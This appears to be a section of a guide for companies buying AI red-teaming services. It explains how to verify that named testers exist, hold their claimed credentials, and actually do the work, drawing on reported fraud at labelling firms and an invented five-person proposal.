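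|---|---|---|
| The person exists | Stolen identity, or a face filter on a video call | Government ID matched to a live face, then an unscripted call |
| The credential is theirs | Invented degree or job, or a namesake's record | Issuer's registry, university, former employer, ORCID record |
| It is current | Expired certificate, or a move to another field | Dates on the issuer's record, date of the last relevant work |
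| The vendor assigned them | Well-known names in the proposal, other people on the job | Named-staff clause, hours for each person |
| They did the work | Shared account, hidden subcontractor or undisclosed AI agent | Individual logins, session logs, a call about one finding |

Small doubts about the five conditions add up. Suppose each condition holds 90% of the time when the ones above it hold, a figure invented for illustration. All five then hold only 59% of the time. In the earlier example, a certificate holder had a 56% chance of being skilled, compared with 30% for a random tester. If a random tester did the work in the other 41% of cases, the chance that a skilled person did it is only about 46%.

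### Checking the person and the credential

The Markup (2026), a US newsroom, described the applications it received after advertising a job online. Several CVs listed work that didn't fit the stated employer but matched the advertisement almost perfectly. One applicant claimed to have worked closely with journalists while at a trucking company, and another claimed to have built the newsroom's website and its Blacklight tool. The newsroom knew the second claim was false, but a company that hires a chemist because it has none would find an invented career in chemistry much harder to recognise.

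Asking whoever issued the credential is safer. Many universities will confirm a degree, directly or through a national service, if the graduate consents. Former employers often confirm only a job title and dates, but that is enough to expose an invented job. The buyer should look up the contact details independently, because a dishonest applicant could give a friend's number.

ORCID, a free register that gives each researcher a unique number, helps distinguish people who share a name. Researchers can fill in much of their own record, so a buyer should check the source beside each entry. A job added by a university is much better evidence than one the researcher typed in. Contest and bug-bounty accounts often show only a nickname, but a tester can prove they control an account by briefly adding an agreed word to its public profile.

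The buyer also needs to know that the person on the call is the one in the records. CBS News reported that an interviewer at Vidoc Security suspected a job candidate of using an AI face filter. He asked the candidate to hold a hand in front of their face, and ended the interview when they refused. He thought the software was unsophisticated, so better filters may pass this test. Unscripted questions about the person's own work also help, because they test knowledge as well as identity.

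### What labelling and expert-matching firms check

Buyers who find testers through a labelling or expert-matching firm often rely on the firm to check them. Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI developers, gives the most detail about how it checks identity. According to Mercor's *ID Verification*, workers must photograph a government ID and record a short selfie video, and they usually have to do so again each time they accept a new offer.

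Mercor is less clear about credentials. Its identity page describes a separate background check that covers employment and education history. But Mercor's *Background Check* lists criminal records, sanctions, professional discipline, lawsuits and watchlists, and includes no step for contacting a university or former employer. Mercor does promise "credential" verification in the summary line of one version of that document. It may well confirm degrees for some projects, so a buyer should ask whether it did so for theirs, and how. Mercor also reuses a cleared check for five years.

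Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that an AI system conducts Mercor's first video interview with applicants, and that the company requires a small percentage of them to share their screens. Applicants can reset the interview from their dashboard and retake it. This helps nervous applicants, but it may let others practise until they pass.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes applicants asking on Reddit how to get through the interview and getting replies from people with doctorates who still had no contract. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that a firm selects the best ones.

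Cheating in remote interviews may be common. The interview platform Fabric analyzed nearly 20,000 interviews from July 2025 to January 2026, according to SHRM, a professional body for human resources. It found signs of cheating by 38.5% of candidates, and by 48% of those for technical jobs. Fabric has a commercial interest in the problem, signs of cheating aren't proof, and the figures cover hiring in general rather than AI red teaming. They are still a good reason for a buyer to hold a short live interview with each tester.

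Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research studies and AI work, advertises more direct checks of expertise. In *The right expertise, when your project needs it*, it promises to compare professional claims with independent sources and, where they exist, official registries, such as the General Medical Council's list of UK doctors. Prolific says candidates also take a test in their field, such as coding problems in the languages a programmer claims to know, and that it admits only the top scorers to its expert pool.

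No official registry lists competent jailbreakers, so a red-teaming buyer would depend mostly on the platform's own tests and should ask to see a sample. Prolific advertises that coders completed security-vulnerability evaluations for a national AI safety institute "at 100% approval". Prolific's customers approve each submission, so this figure measures whether the institute accepted the work, not how many vulnerabilities the coders missed.

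Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D ..." in its pool, and Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum recording artists, according to an extract from The Verge on beSpacific. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a newsletter summary of earlier reporting by The Verge, describes qualification exams, training and performance monitoring at Surge AI and at Remotasks, a division of Scale AI. The work there included tasks as simple as drawing boxes around objects, so passing those exams may be weak evidence of skill in chemistry.

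A programme meant to use experts can also fail to provide them. Futurism, citing Inc.'s reporting on internal documents, describes "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme meant to have authorities in the relevant fields train Google's systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, incorrect information and text from GPT models. Scale AI may have improved its vetting since then, but a buyer can't tell that from the size of its contributor pool.

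### A declared expertise that made no difference

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) is a small test of what happens when a buyer relies on people's own descriptions of their expertise. Each of the 73 participants read 48 Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

The 41 crowdworkers who declared skills in "English language" on Prolific scored 68.5%, and another 25 who hadn't declared them scored 69.0%. On these results, the declaration had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Seven local students, whom Hartmann recruited for their high performance in linguistics classes, scored 80.8%, although unlike the crowdworkers they weren't native speakers.

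Hartmann doesn't conclude that knowledge of linguistics is useless for this task. More likely, Prolific's wording didn't make clear that "English language" meant linguistics. The students' lead also wasn't statistically significant, and two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which probably helped.

The pronoun-sorting result suggests that a buyer should find out what people had to do to appear in a category such as "chemistry expert". If they only ticked a box, a short test on the buyer's own material would be more useful. The result isn't evidence against Prolific's checks for its expert pool, because these crowdworkers described themselves instead of going through those checks, and sorting pronouns is very different from red teaming.

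### When somebody else does the work

An identity check at sign-up shows who opened an account, but another person can use it afterwards. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for AI trainers, and on competitors including Prolific. People in low-wage countries buy accounts from richer countries because the pay is higher. They hide their location with residential proxies, which make their traffic appear to come from a home elsewhere.

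The reporters posed as account owners and buyers. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked one of them for Spanish identity details to open an Outlier account, and the reporters stopped when the platform asked for a photo ID. In another attempt, they paid $100 for an account, but the seller withheld it and demanded $50 more. Some sellers in this market are therefore defrauding buyers.

Other evidence suggests that people work under borrowed names. After the reporters advertised for someone to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, a man offered his skills in maths, chemistry and biology. He showed them a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before, and said the owner gave him half the pay. A buyer who saw only that account would have attributed his chemistry answers to the account's owner.

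Platforms catch some of these people. One man told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity and looks for suspicious behaviour, but it didn't directly answer whether it could be certain that account holders did their own work. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the outlet flagged them.

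Stolen identities are harder to catch. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports, citing multiple sources, that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past its identity checks. This was a suspicion, but a buyer would rely on those checks.

A firm's own staff can also bypass its selection process. Former employees told Forbes that a Mercor manager on the Anthropic account had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor fired him, recovered the money and said the affair cost customers nothing. In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, a former employee says that the project required PhD-level computer science and that the father did most of the work.

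By that account the father was a computer science expert, so the work may have been good. But Forbes's sources say Anthropic didn't know about the incident. A customer in that position could have checked the credentials of everyone it believed to be on the project and still not known who did most of the work.

A vendor could truthfully count qualified people among its experts even if they had never tested anything. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, the sociologist Casilli cites an Africa Uncensored investigation into thousands of highly credentialed people whom companies recruited as "AI tutors" and then left idle.

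### Contract terms and session logs

A named-staff clause lists the people who will do the work, their tasks and their minimum hours. Without minimum hours, a vendor could satisfy the clause by having its best-known expert attend one meeting. The clause should also require the vendor to get the buyer's written consent before replacing anyone, and to choose a replacement with a similar background.

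The contract should also forbid subcontracting and account sharing unless the buyer agrees in advance. It should require the staff list to name everyone who attacks the system or grades its answers, since a ban on "subcontractors" alone may be too vague. Many testers are themselves contractors, and the vendor may not count them as subcontractors. The list should also include AI agents, with the name of whoever supervises them.

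Session logs help the buyer check whether the vendor kept to the agreed terms. The buyer gives each tester a separate login, protected by a second factor such as a code on the tester's phone. The system records the account, the time, the model version, and every input and reply. The report lists a session number for each finding, so the buyer can trace the finding to a specific account and time.

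Grading usually happens outside the tested system, so it needs its own record of who rated each answer and when. If one chemist's account rated 400 answers in two hours, an average of 18 seconds each, the chemist either barely read them or had a program rate them.

Logs can't prove who was at the keyboard, because a tester can give someone else both a password and a code. Monitoring software helps only a little. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company had caught some of them using AI to do their reviews. OpenAI has reported that suspected fraudulent remote workers used its models to help write tools that move a mouse automatically or keep a computer awake. Steady activity is therefore weak evidence that the right person was working.

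A short call with the tester is harder to fake. The buyer picks two or three sessions at random, including one in which the tester found nothing, and asks why the tester changed approach at a particular point. Planting a few known flaws would also test the quality of the work, whoever did it.

### Testers who need anonymity

Some testers have good reasons not to give their names. A biologist publicly known for judging weapons-related answers might face harassment or be approached by people who want that knowledge. Someone with a security clearance may not be allowed to describe past work, and a detailed account of hazardous research could be dangerous. Contracts can also prevent people from speaking openly. One freelancer who trained a leading AI lab's models spoke to Bianet only under a pseudonym because of the confidentiality clauses in her contract.

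Collecting testers' identities creates the risk of a data breach. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed a major one. Gazetteer SF reports at least seven class-action lawsuits over it. Mercor (2026) says it has since tightened its network controls and now has independent researchers test its security. Outside providers process its workers' ID documents and background-check data, which should limit what a thief can take from Mercor but also means that more companies hold sensitive records.

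The vendor can reveal the testers' names to the buyer alone. One or two people at the buyer's company could see the testers' CVs under a confidentiality agreement, check their IDs on a video call without keeping copies, and contact their universities. The published report would refer to "Tester C, a virologist with six years of laboratory work". These checks are probably enough for most commercial engagements.

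If even the buyer shouldn't know a tester's name, a law firm, auditor or university could confirm specific facts about the tester. A useful confirmation would state that the person who used account C holds a doctorate in virology, that the awarding university confirmed this on a given date, and that the same person graded the biology answers. A letter stating that "all testers are suitably qualified" would be of little use. The buyer should also ask who paid for the confirmation and which documents the third party saw.

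Testers can use the same pseudonym throughout the logs, findings and ratings. The buyer can then see how much of the work each tester did, and question them by voice or text, without learning who they are. This doesn't help with classified experience, which a private buyer usually can't confirm. If the vendor refuses every form of confirmation, the buyer should treat the tester as lacking the claimed credential.

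### A proposal with five experts

In this invented example, the cleaning-products company receives an offer of 120 hours of testing on its chatbot. The proposal names five experts under the heading "Your team" but does not list their tasks. The company asks how many hours each person will work on this job, and on which tasks.

| Person | Description in the proposal | Vendor's answer about hours |
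|---|---|---|
| A | Chemistry professor with 60 papers | 4, reviewing findings |
| B | OSAI holder and former penetration tester | 4, managing the project |
| C | Chemical safety inspector for 12 years | None planned, "available on request" |
| D | Top-ten finisher in an AI red-teaming contest | None planned, "available on request" |
| E | AI safety analyst | 112, testing and grading |

The company then asks who needs a login. The vendor requests one account, for E, which confirms that only E will do any testing.

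The buyer also asks who will decide whether an answer about chemicals is dangerous. The vendor replies that E will grade every answer and A will review the ones E marks as serious. If E thinks the cupboard answer is fine, no chemist will see it, so the expertise behind the professor's 60 papers won't help catch the chatbot's most important mistake.

Next, the company asks to speak briefly with everyone on the list. The vendor worries that a customer might try to hire its staff, so it joins the calls. A has agreed to the four hours. C gave permission two years ago to appear in proposals and has heard nothing since. D has taken a job elsewhere.

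E is a contractor with two years of labelling work and some good jailbreaks, which E explains well. When the company asks whether anyone else will help, E mentions a friend who sometimes takes over in the evenings. The vendor didn't know about the friend, and its draft contract doesn't forbid the arrangement.

E may still be a good person to run the conversations. The company asks the vendor to move 20 of E's hours to C, who will help choose the threats and grade every answer about storing or handling chemicals. The contract lists both names and their minimum hours and bans sharing accounts, and the company issues two logins. If C isn't available, the company could pay less for E's work alone and hire its own safety specialist to read the transcripts.
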